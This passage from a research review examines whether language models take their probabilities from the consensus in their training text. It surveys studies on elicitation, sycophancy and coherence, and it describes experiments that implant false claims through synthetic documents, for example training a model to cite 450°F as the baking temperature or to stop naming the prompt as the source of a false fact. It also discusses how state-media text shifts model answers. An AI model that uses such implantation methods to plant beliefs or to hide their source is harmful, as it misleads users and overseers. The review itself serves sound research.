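Other comparisons found closer agreement. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar trends in Llama-3.3-70B's stated and next-word probabilities on 191 graduate-level science problems, although the next-word probabilities varied more. A check of GPT-5.2 on 30 problems found a similar pattern, but with a moderate systematic difference between the two kinds of probability.

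A stricter test compares a model's stated probability with its decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. Suppose a model gives two patients the same probability of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the risk, the diagnosis should not help predict which patient is ill. If it does help, the model used information that the stated probability left out.

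Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases each. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decision carried some information about the true condition that its stated probability lacked. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% to 6% for the others, with wide margins of uncertainty. For the stronger models, the stated probability was a fairly good but incomplete summary. Passing the test would not have proved that the stated probability was sincere, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport its credence and act as if the misreported value were its real one.

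Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number per case could predict most of a capable model's answers and decisions. Using two numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. This is some reason to think that asking capable models for a probability and having them bet measure much the same thing. But none of the questions had a widely published probability that a model could repeat when asked and ignore when betting.

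The size of a bet can also indicate how confident a model is. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models bet a fictional currency on whether six others would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for bets under 1,000. However, a stake cannot be converted into a probability without a record of many earlier bets.

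### Whether confidence drives behaviour

A model's probability may agree with its choices without either causing the other. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied this by letting models decline to answer. GPT-4o, an older model, first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers took its confidence from the next-word probabilities and rescaled these to match its accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

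GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where its confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and a 10-point rise in confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. Stated confidence, which the researchers obtained separately, also helped predict abstention, although it was worse for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

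To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it answered 500 questions. They added or subtracted a pattern of activity that distinguished high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the lowest setting to 7.0% at the highest, and changes in the model's confidence accounted for about two-thirds of the effect. Some of this effect was built into the design, because "high confidence" meant that the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining. Even so, a quantity inside the model appears to affect both its probabilities and its choices, which counts against the view that the model makes up every number on the spot. But like Smolin and Wilder's tests, the experiment can't determine where that quantity comes from.

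### Repetition and rewording

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with repeated sampling on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave an answer with a confidence, then answered the same question three more times. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Sonnet. The corresponding figures for agreement among the repeated answers were 77% and 79%.

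Repetition did worse partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers supported the original one in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These are very small numbers, but they illustrate a general weakness of counting. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer in every run, and counting will then make that answer look certain.

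Meyer and colleagues also kept each answer fixed and changed only the request for confidence. They asked for the probability that the answer was correct on a scale from 0 to 100, or for the probability that it was wrong. Compared with an earlier request for the probability of being correct, these versions changed the stated confidence by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. Yamin and colleagues instead told models that a squared-error score would measure their accuracy. This changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repeating the question did, but changed Llama-4 Scout's considerably more.

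Whether such shifts matter depends on the size of the gap under study. A five-point shift hardly affects a comparison between a press consensus of 20% and evidence that supports 60%. On the extinction question, it would equal the whole gap between the researchers' median of 5% and the models' 10%.

The instructions in a prompt can affect a model's response more than the question does. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The researchers used the paraphrase that worked best. So when a model fails to act on its confidence, the prompt can be the cause.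 But choosing the prompt that gives the expected behaviour also makes the model look more consistent than an ordinary user would find it.

### Movement towards the user's opinion

A question often reveals what the user thinks, and the model may adjust its answer to agree. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured this across 18 models, using 349 statements and more than 11,000 prompts. For each statement, the prompts ranged from sceptical to convinced, and the researchers screened out those that supplied new evidence. Other language models then judged how much credence each prompt and each reply expressed. For every statement, Botas and colleagues fitted

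logit c = α + β logit v,

where v is the credence expressed by the user and c the credence expressed in the reply (not the consensus, as in the earlier formula). The Pander Score is the average slope β, multiplied by 100. At 0, the user's opinion makes no difference. At 100, the reply moves as far as the user does.

In conversation, the flagship models scored from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. A model with a slope of 0.28 that would express 50% to a neutral user would express about 40% to a user who seemed to put the chance at 20%, and about 60% to one who seemed to put it at 80%. Every model deferred more when users assigned a task that took the claim for granted. The flagship models then scored from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19.

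A study of inheritance must therefore use prompts that do not hint at an opinion. If most users who ask about a scientific dispute share the press consensus, and their wording shows it, a model that agrees with its users would repeat the consensus without having inherited it from the corpus. However, the scores measure deference in ordinary-language replies, and a model may defer more or less when asked for only a number.

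### Coherence checks

Elicited probabilities should also fit together. If a model gives 70% to the ceasefire holding and, in another conversation, 40% to its not holding, the two add up to 110%. Someone could sell the model a bet on each outcome at those prices, collect 1.10 and pay out exactly 1 whatever happens. Such a set of bets, which wins in every case, is called a Dutch book. The guaranteed profit here is 0.10, or 0.05 for each unit of total stake, and for any such pair it is

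|P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / 2.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) extended this to larger sets of questions about a stock's return the next day. For instance, the probabilities of a small fall and a small rise should add up to the probability of either, but one model gave 40% for the fall, 38.33% for the rise and 81.67% for either. The researchers calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's full set of answers. This profit also equals the largest gap between any answer and the matching probability in the closest coherent set.

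All 15 models tested were incoherent, but the degree varied widely. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though more coherent models tended to be more accurate. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding a summary of past returns improved coherence, while naming the company or adding a news headline worsened it. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

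Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities are consistent when a question is split into cases. If a model gives a 50% chance that peace talks continue, a 90% chance that the ceasefire holds if they do and a 30% chance if they don't, its overall probability that the ceasefire holds should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%, so an answer of 70% would be inconsistent. On the medical tasks, the models' answers usually violated this rule by much more than a simple statistical model's did. Models whose probabilities matched their decisions well did not necessarily follow the rule more closely.

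A model's probabilities can be incoherent because it echoes contradictory texts in its corpus or because it reasons badly from evidence, so incoherence alone doesn't show echo. Hofweber and colleagues expect the first kind of incoherence in a model after pretraining alone, and they mention related work in which models' internal probabilities seemed to follow the degree of incoherence in specially prepared training text. Coherence doesn't prove independence either, because a model that had absorbed a full set of market prices would have inherited their coherence. Coherence checks are more useful for finding out how precise an elicited number is. If direct questions give 70% and the split gives 60%, it makes little sense to base an argument about inheritance on a five-point difference.

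### What post-training does to calibration

Rewarding a slightly preferred answer can turn a modest majority into near-certainty, as the earlier formula for post-training illustrated. An assistant's next-word probabilities may therefore be too extreme even when it ranks the answers well. Kumaran and colleagues' data on GPT-4o fit this pattern. To match confidence with accuracy, they had to divide the scores behind the model's probabilities by 4.1, which would turn a 99% preference between two options into about 75%. The adjusted confidence was well calibrated, and it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 90% of the time.

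Studies disagree about how reliable a model's stated probabilities are. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that the numbers chat models state are often better calibrated than their next-word probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. Differences between models and tasks may explain part of the conflict. A badly calibrated method can also rank answers well, so which method performs better can depend on whether researchers test calibration or ranking.

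A model's stated confidence can even be higher when its answer is wrong. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested open-weight models from four families on questions that included plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Stated confidence was highest when the models were fabricating an answer. On the measure for which Meyer and colleagues found 94% to 96%, the result was only 28% to 36%, below the 50% that guessing would give. Meyer and colleagues used different models and trivia questions with real answers, so both results can be right. The reversal appeared in both the pretrained models and their post-trained versions, so post-training neither created nor removed it.

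None of these results isolates what post-training does to calibration. Doing so would require comparing the same model's probabilities before and after post-training, on the same questions and with the same method. The right answers to contested questions may also be unknown, so researchers have to assume that calibration on trivia or science problems carries over to them.

### Asking for the consensus and the model's own estimate

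The most direct way to test for inheritance is to ask a model what probability experts or a market would give, and to ask for its own estimate in a separate conversation. In a shared conversation, a model that had just written "experts would say 10%" might stay close to that figure. The researcher should word each question in several neutral ways, and also needs the real consensus from a survey or a market price on a known date.

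This yields three numbers: the real consensus c, the model's report of the consensus ĉ, and its own estimate m. On the extinction question, c is 5% if the relevant group is the surveyed researchers. Suppose a model reported their median as 10% and also gave 10% as its own estimate. The shared error would suggest that the model's estimate is tied to its mistaken figure for the consensus. If it correctly reported 5% but gave 10% as its own estimate, it would not simply be repeating the researchers' median. It could still have inherited the 10% from the press, so the experimenter would have to ask it about the consensus of several groups.

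ĉ and m can also agree because the model's own estimate shapes the consensus it reports. A model with no clear record of expert opinion might attribute its own estimate to the experts, and the two numbers would match even though the real consensus influenced neither. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, and *People will agree what I think* (2024) investigates whether language models do something similar. One way to tell which direction the influence runs would be to compare questions that have a widely reported survey result the model can quote with similar questions that no survey covered.

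No published study appears to ask models, on contested questions, for both their own probability and a forecast of other people's, and then compare the two. The closest method is a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the rule to train models to be less deferential. The rule can elicit an opinion and a forecast of other people's opinions separately, but the paper uses it to reward honest answers, not to trace where an answer came from.

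Running the comparison on a few hundred forecasting questions, with m, ĉ and c all on the log-odds scale, would take little compute. If m were closer to ĉ than to c wherever the model misjudged the consensus, shared evidence alone would be hard-pressed to explain the pattern, though the direction of influence on any single question would remain uncertain.

### Whether a model names what moved its answer

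To find out whether inheritance is silent, one has to know what moved the answer and then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Researchers can arrange that by planting a hint. They ask a question once without the hint and once with it, for example with a note that a professor chose option B. Among the answers that switch to B, they count how many explanations mention the professor. If the hint changed 40 answers and 12 explanations mentioned it, the influence was silent in 28 cases, or 70%. (These figures are invented too.)

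*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) provides evidence that hints of this kind change answers, which is the first half of such a test. It attached endorsements from people of increasing expertise to answers in mathematics, law and medicine. Models followed endorsements from professors or board-certified physicians more than those from students. When the endorsed answer was wrong, a more authoritative source made models change their answers more often and become more confident in the error. Models that reason at length were about as susceptible as others. The second half of the test would count how many explanations name the endorser, to show whether models were influenced without saying so.

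Another reason for caution is that a model can in effect settle on a choice well before its written reasoning states it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted models at many points in their reasoning and forced them to choose an action. In 753 decisions where the written reasoning stated a choice, the forced choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The reasoning still mattered, since the preferred action changed six times per decision on average before it settled, and changes became rarer as the reasoning went on.

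Even if a model always acknowledged planted hints, that would not show that it can identify the sources of an inherited opinion. A hint is in the prompt, where the model can quote it and the researcher can remove it. An inherited opinion comes from many training documents, and the model may have no usable record of which ones shaped its answer. It could write "surveys of experts suggest about 10%" because that is a familiar way to justify the number, even if the surveys did not produce it. Kauk's count of explanations that mention experts or surveys is therefore weak evidence about the source of the 10%.

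### Which measurements can support a claim of inheritance

For capable models, the best single measure is the probability the model states when asked, averaged over fresh conversations and several neutral wordings of the question. Offering the model bets with different payoffs can then show whether it acts on that number. The probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no", and counts of its answers when the question is repeated, are less suitable because they can overstate the probability of the likelier answer, which can then be mistaken for a confident consensus. They are still useful for ranking statements or for studying how a pretrained model continues a text.

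A gap between a model's probability and the consensus means little unless it is larger than the effects of rewording the question and of incoherence among the model's answers. If it is larger, asking the model separately for the consensus can help identify whose opinion its probability resembles. Elicitation alone cannot establish inheritance, which requires making the same careful measurements on models whose training text differed in opinion but not in evidence or, failing that, on questions where opinion and evidence diverged at known dates.

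## Whether models follow the amount of text or the quality of evidence

The most direct way to tell whether a model follows the amount of text or the evidence in it is to change its training text and see whether its answers change. Training a leading model from scratch on a different corpus costs far too much for most researchers, so they usually train a finished model further. Changing the prompt is cheaper still, but it shows how a model weighs sources presented side by side, which may differ from how it learns from them during training.

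In an early attempt in 2023, Chu and colleagues further trained language models on news, television or radio content and used them to predict how people with the same media diet would answer surveys. The predictions had some success, which suggested that a model's answers can reflect the outlets it was trained on. Later work uses models that the public consults.

### State-controlled media

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, combined six studies to test whether governments that control their press also influence models trained on it. One study compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so each country's press probably supplies much of the text about its politics in that language. They asked four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, about 134 questions per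 country in both English and the national language. They then used a language model to judge which answer was more favourable to the country.

The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the answer in English. For the countries with the freest press, the two languages came out about even, or the national language gave the less favourable answer. The pattern remained when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. This is only a correlation, and languages differ in many ways besides press freedom.

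To trace how state media might reach a model, the researchers collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They then looked for long overlaps in wording between these articles and nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web pages. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

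Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the copies had spread to other parts of the web, where they may not be labeled as official text. This resembles the earlier example in which five people looked into a question and 95 copied them, but here a few offices wrote the scripts and millions of pages repeat their wording.

The training data of commercial models is not public, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models could complete 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. Given the first ten words, the models produced a near match to the rest for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models had probably trained on this text, but recall alone does not show that the text changed their answers.

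The causal evidence comes from Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese text. The researchers continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web text. Every version then got the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a version trained without the extra documents. If the documents had no effect, each version should give the answer more favourable to China's government about half the time.

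After 6,400 scripted articles, the model did so almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state news had a smaller effect, and ordinary web text had the smallest. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 unscripted articles answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

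Commercial models show the pattern one would expect if similar text had influenced them. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with each pair of answers translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. When a language model was the judge, the figures for questions about China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, so greater size did not reduce the effect. Questions from real users produced the same tendency.

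All these percentages count how often one answer is more favourable than another, not by how much. If further training made every answer slightly more favourable to the government, the new version would come out ahead in 100% of the comparisons. An answer can also become more favourable by leaving out criticism, while the model's credence in every disputed fact stays the same. The study did not ask models for the probability of any claim, so it doesn't show whether exposure to state media would raise a model's credence in a claim from 20% to 25% or to 80%.

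The further training also favored the new articles, because what a model learns last tends to overwrite what it learned before. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as a copy of commercial training.

The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is more relevant to whether models follow the amount of text or its quality. The model saw equal numbers of both, on similar topics, so the number of articles cannot explain the difference in their effects. Uniform wording may explain it, and the researchers expect an institution to have more influence when it phrases its key ideas consistently. But the scripted articles may also have praised the government more strongly, and the study didn't separate the effect of wording from that of stronger praise.

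### Implanting a false claim

A more controlled method is to invent a claim, write documents that take it for granted and train a model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims in *Believe It or Not*, usually training Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. One set gave 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the trained model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

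They then tested how firmly the model held the belief by checking whether it applied the claim in indirectly related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, whether it kept the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its response to true statements. For comparison, they also put each claim in the prompt of an unchanged model.

Models applied the claims whether they got them from a prompt or from training, but when challenged, the trained models mostly kept the claims, while the prompted ones often gave them up. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, though the researchers tested only up to about 1,200 tokens, far less than current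 models often use.

The internal evidence was more mixed. A simple classifier, trained on the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones, labelled most implanted claims true and the facts they replaced false. A stricter classifier could still pick out most of the implanted claims, but not the most plausible ones.

Models did not consistently treat implanted claims as true when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted fairly well whether training would implant it. The models' resistance to such claims could reflect either the quality of the existing evidence or the amount of text, because the original corpus also contained far more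 text about gravity than about, say, a golfer's career decisions.

Whether a model names its source for a claim also depends on whether the claim was in its prompt or implanted by training, which matters for silent inheritance. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) placed false facts in a labelled part of Qwen3-8B's prompt. When the unchanged model used such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Versions trained on documents that asserted the fact stated it as their own knowledge.

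Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the model's internal activity into words. When the unchanged model processed a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent. These words were much less prominent in a model that had learned the same fact from documents, although that model still registered other false facts as false. A model may therefore absorb a claim in training without any sign that it is false or any link to its source.

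It is also easy to train a model not to cite the prompt. The researchers trained one model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt before it, and then gave the model new facts. The share of answers that used the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

### More copies or better sources

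Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents. Belief typically began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and the least plausible claims needed the most. The documents made up half of a short final round of training, and the other half contained no organised opposition to their claims. It would therefore be misleading to compare them with a full corpus of 10 trillion tokens, of which 5 million is one part in two million.

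When the researchers kept the amount of training constant, a much smaller set of documents, repeated many times, implanted the more plausible claims about as well as the full 40,000. Repetition was less effective only for the least plausible claims. Belief in one of them fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 repeated documents replaced the full set.

This seems to favour echo, because rereading a document adds no information, but it could also reflect slow learning. Each training step changes a model only slightly, so the model may need many passes to absorb what a document contains, just as a student may need to read a textbook several times. To establish that the model is instead counting copies as separate evidence, one would have to show that extra copies still raise its probability after it has fully learned the content.

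With 40,000 documents in every case, paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as documents of many kinds when the model was asked directly about a claim, but the varied documents were much better at getting the model to apply the claim elsewhere. A study that uses only direct questions could therefore miss much of the effect of varied sources.

The apparent authority of the sources made almost no difference to whether the models accepted a claim. The researchers rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to no identifiable source, and the models accepted it about equally often. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance on some tests. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered much more.

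This is the closest thing to a test of source quality with the amount of text held fixed, and it does not favour the evidence explanation. The test is limited, though, because each model saw only one kind of source, so none was trained on reliable and unreliable sources that disagreed. A famous name is also a poor proxy for strong evidence, such as a good trial. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to trust reliable-looking documents more.

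Krestnikov also varied the proportion of wrong solutions in his experiments with mathematics problems. When 60% of the solutions followed one consistent false rule, the models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, they favoured the false solution in 90% of pairs.

Random errors had less influence. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 20%. The model with 86 million parameters gave it 36%.

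Consistent errors in ordinary prose gave a similar result. Krestnikov trained small models on equal shares of original Wikipedia paragraphs and altered versions in which, for example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models showed no preference for the originals. This swap is extreme because it changes the supporting details along with the error. A real misconception usually leaves some contrary evidence in place, which a more capable model might use.

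Text about contested questions often attributes an opinion to somebody ("analysts expect a recession"). *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* suggests that attribution weakens the text's effect on a model's own beliefs but doesn't remove it. The researchers trained models on reactions that stemmed from a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of answers expressing that belief by 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 points when they were the thoughts of a person called Sam, and 11.2 points when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The result may not carry over from beliefs about the self to economic forecasts, but it gives a reason to test whether reported opinions affect a model's own estimates.

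### A correlation between frequency and fact-checking

If models follow the amount of text, they should more readily accept claims that people make often. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) looked for this link in three older models. They took statements about climate that the models had correctly labelled false and rewrote them with expressions of uncertainty, such as "may" or "it is believed that". The label changed from false to something else in about 25% of cases overall, and in about half of cases for phrases about belief.

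The researchers also asked each model how often people make a statement of this type, on a scale from 1 to 100. A "not false" verdict was more likely when the guess was higher. Each point multiplied the odds of that verdict by 1.071 for GPT-4o, 1.049 for DeepSeek-v2 and 1.025 for LLaMA3. A guess ten points higher would about double the odds for GPT-4o but raise them by only 28% for LLaMA3. For LLaMA3 and DeepSeek-v2, the guesses explained very little of the variation in verdicts.

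The correlation does not show that frequency caused the verdicts. Van de Sande and colleagues measured the model's guess about frequency, not how often a statement appears in its corpus. A model might rate a statement as plausible and, because of that rating, guess that the statement is common.

The rewording could also affect both answers. "Some people believe the Earth is flat" is a common kind of statement, and it is true, because it is about people's beliefs and not the Earth's shape. A model can correctly stop calling such a sentence false without becoming more confident that the Earth is flat. A causal test would keep the wording fixed, change how often the training text asserts the sentence, and measure the model's credence in it.

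### Which passages persuade a model

In a prompt, researchers can control both the number of sources and their quality. Bayes' rule specifies how much each new passage should count. In log-odds, for a claim H and a piece of evidence E,

logit P(H | E) = logit P(H) + ln[P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% probability, then finds a passage that would be three times as likely to exist if the claim were true than if it were false. The reader should raise the probability to 75%. A second, independent passage of the same strength should raise it to 90%. If the second passage is instead a word-for-word copy of the first, the probability should stay at 75%.

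In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on conflicts of this kind. Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, place or product. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers measured how far the probability of each answer shifted when they attributed the tables to different sources. Because the facts were invented, the models had no earlier knowledge of them, so the experiment does not test whether new information can override what a model learned in training.

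Without repetition, most models favoured governments over newspapers, and both over individual people and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually preferred the same source, and more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, the model stated the opposite preference to the one it had acted on.

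Repetition reversed the models' preference for a government source over social media users. The researchers varied only how the prompt presented the users' support. When one user's table appeared twice, the models shifted towards it by an average of 30 points and favoured it over the government's. Two different users with a table each had a similar effect, about 34 points. But when the prompt named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's table. Repeating one user's table therefore moved the models about five times as far as naming a second user, even though a second user may add some evidence and a repeated table adds none.

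This is strong evidence that these models respond to the amount of text in a prompt. However, they had to answer with a letter without reasoning first, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order. Further training worked better, so the weakness is not built into language models. In the small model Gemma-3-4B, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the repetition effect by up to 79% and kept most of the preference for better sources.

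A model may recognise a bad source and repeat it anyway. *The SMeL Test* (2025) told models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had nothing reliable. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy information in nearly every case. They did much better on another task in the benchmark, which suggests that they could tell sources apart but had trouble not copying the text they were given. Models that reasoned at length were clearly better on that task, but even they sometimes warned against a source and then used it.

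Schuster and colleagues cite findings that models also favour passages that are more relevant to the question, agree with what the models learned in training, or were generated by a language model. These preferences could be mistaken for good judgment about sources, because reliable passages are often relevant and familiar too.

The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the choice between conflicting sources as an open problem and describes a better test. Researchers would pair each question with a verified update, a plausible but false update, and evidence too weak to settle it. They would vary dates and independent origin separately from how persuasively the passage is written, and count both justified and unjustified changes of answer. The false updates are essential because a model that changes its answer for every well-written passage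 would score well on the verified updates alone.

### Whether confidence moves with the evidence

A model can choose the better passage and still adjust its probability by the wrong amount. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compared the confidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated when given different kinds of evidence. The table gives GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Evidence in the prompt | What Bayes' rule suggests | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
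|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| A correct supporting passage | Higher | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| The same passage with its sentences changed to conflict with the truth | Lower | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| The correct passage plus half as many conflicting sentences | Less than with the correct passage alone | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| A passage about another question | No change | 86.1% | 70.0% |
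| The right answer, reached by a guess or faulty reasoning | Little change | 90.2% | 88.0% |

Good evidence raised confidence and conflicting evidence lowered it, as they should. But an irrelevant passage lowered confidence slightly more than a conflicting one did, and adding contradictions to a good passage had almost no effect. Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence and found that more credible, detailed, recent or experimental evidence produced higher stated confidence, although accuracy did not always improve.

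These are old models, and the test does not strictly apply Bayes' rule, because the confidence refers to whatever answer the model gives, which can change with the evidence. A fall from 92.5% to 86.1% may therefore combine a change of confidence with a change of answer. In a cleaner test, the model would give the probability of the same statement before and after seeing the evidence.

*Same Answer, Different Future* does this with coin tosses, for which the correct revision is known. It separates the content of a belief, which is the current estimate, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the estimate is worth. (It is unrelated to the weight w in the earlier formula.) For someone who starts with no view about the coin and sees k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

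(k + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads by adding one head and one tail to the observed counts. It gives 50% after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the first estimate rises to 14/20, or 70%, but the second rises only to 33/58, or about 57%. The two estimates had the same content at the start, 50%, but the second had more weight because it was based on 40 tosses instead of 2.

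To measure a model's weight, the researchers varied the proportion of heads in the old and the new evidence and recorded how strongly each affected the final estimate. If a is the effect of the old evidence, S the effect of the new and m the number of new tosses, then

weight = m × a/S.

If the old evidence has twice the effect of 16 new tosses, it is worth 32 tosses. By this measure, 64 tosses should be worth 64, whether the prompt lists every outcome or gives only the totals. In nine open models that answered without reasoning, a full list of 64 tosses was worth between 20 and 53, and a summary of the same tosses was worth between 9 and 151.

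The wording of the question also mattered. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, gave the summary as much weight as 9 tosses when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred, and as much as 25 tosses when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. The mathematics is the same in both cases. The form of new evidence mattered too, and 16 new tosses moved several models' estimates about twice as far when the prompt gave the tosses as a count.

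Written reasoning largely solved the problem. When three of the models first wrote down the old and new counts, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the evidence was a summary or a full list. Among the newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, though Claude's reasoning step cannot be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the full list. Current models can therefore weigh evidence almost correctly when the amounts are explicit and the models work through them, but in most contested questions the amounts are not explicit.

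The paper proposes that models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, then work out again how much weight to give it from the text in their context. If so, a model could be worse at weighing a probability it learned in training than one given in a prompt, because it can't reread the training documents. A model might put the risk of extinction at 10% without any record of whether that figure came from one early estimate or many independent ones.

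*Same Answer, Different Future* suggests a way to test beliefs learned in training, though it did not test them itself. Researchers could train one model on examples of the evidence and another directly on the resulting probability until both gave the same answer, then show both the same contrary evidence. If the models revised their answers at different rates, the method might help distinguish an inherited probability from one based on evidence.

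## What the knowledge cutoff does to a model's probabilities

Each new model trains on later text than the one before, so the consensus in the training corpus shifts between models without any experimenter changing it. If models inherit their probabilities from that consensus, the probabilities should be out of date in a predictable direction. To test this, researchers need to know the date of the consensus that a model's probabilities reflect, and the developer's published cutoff is only a rough guide to it.

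### Why the effective date is earlier than the stated one

People keep writing about a month's events for years. Suppose half of all the text about them appears within a year, half of the rest in the second year, and so on. A corpus collected today would then contain 75% of the eventual text about events from two years ago, 50% for events from one year ago and only 6% for events from last month. The text about the latest months would also be mostly first reports, because later analyses and corrections would not have been written yet. This is presumably why Anthropic lists a reliable knowledge date for some models that is earlier than the end of their training data.

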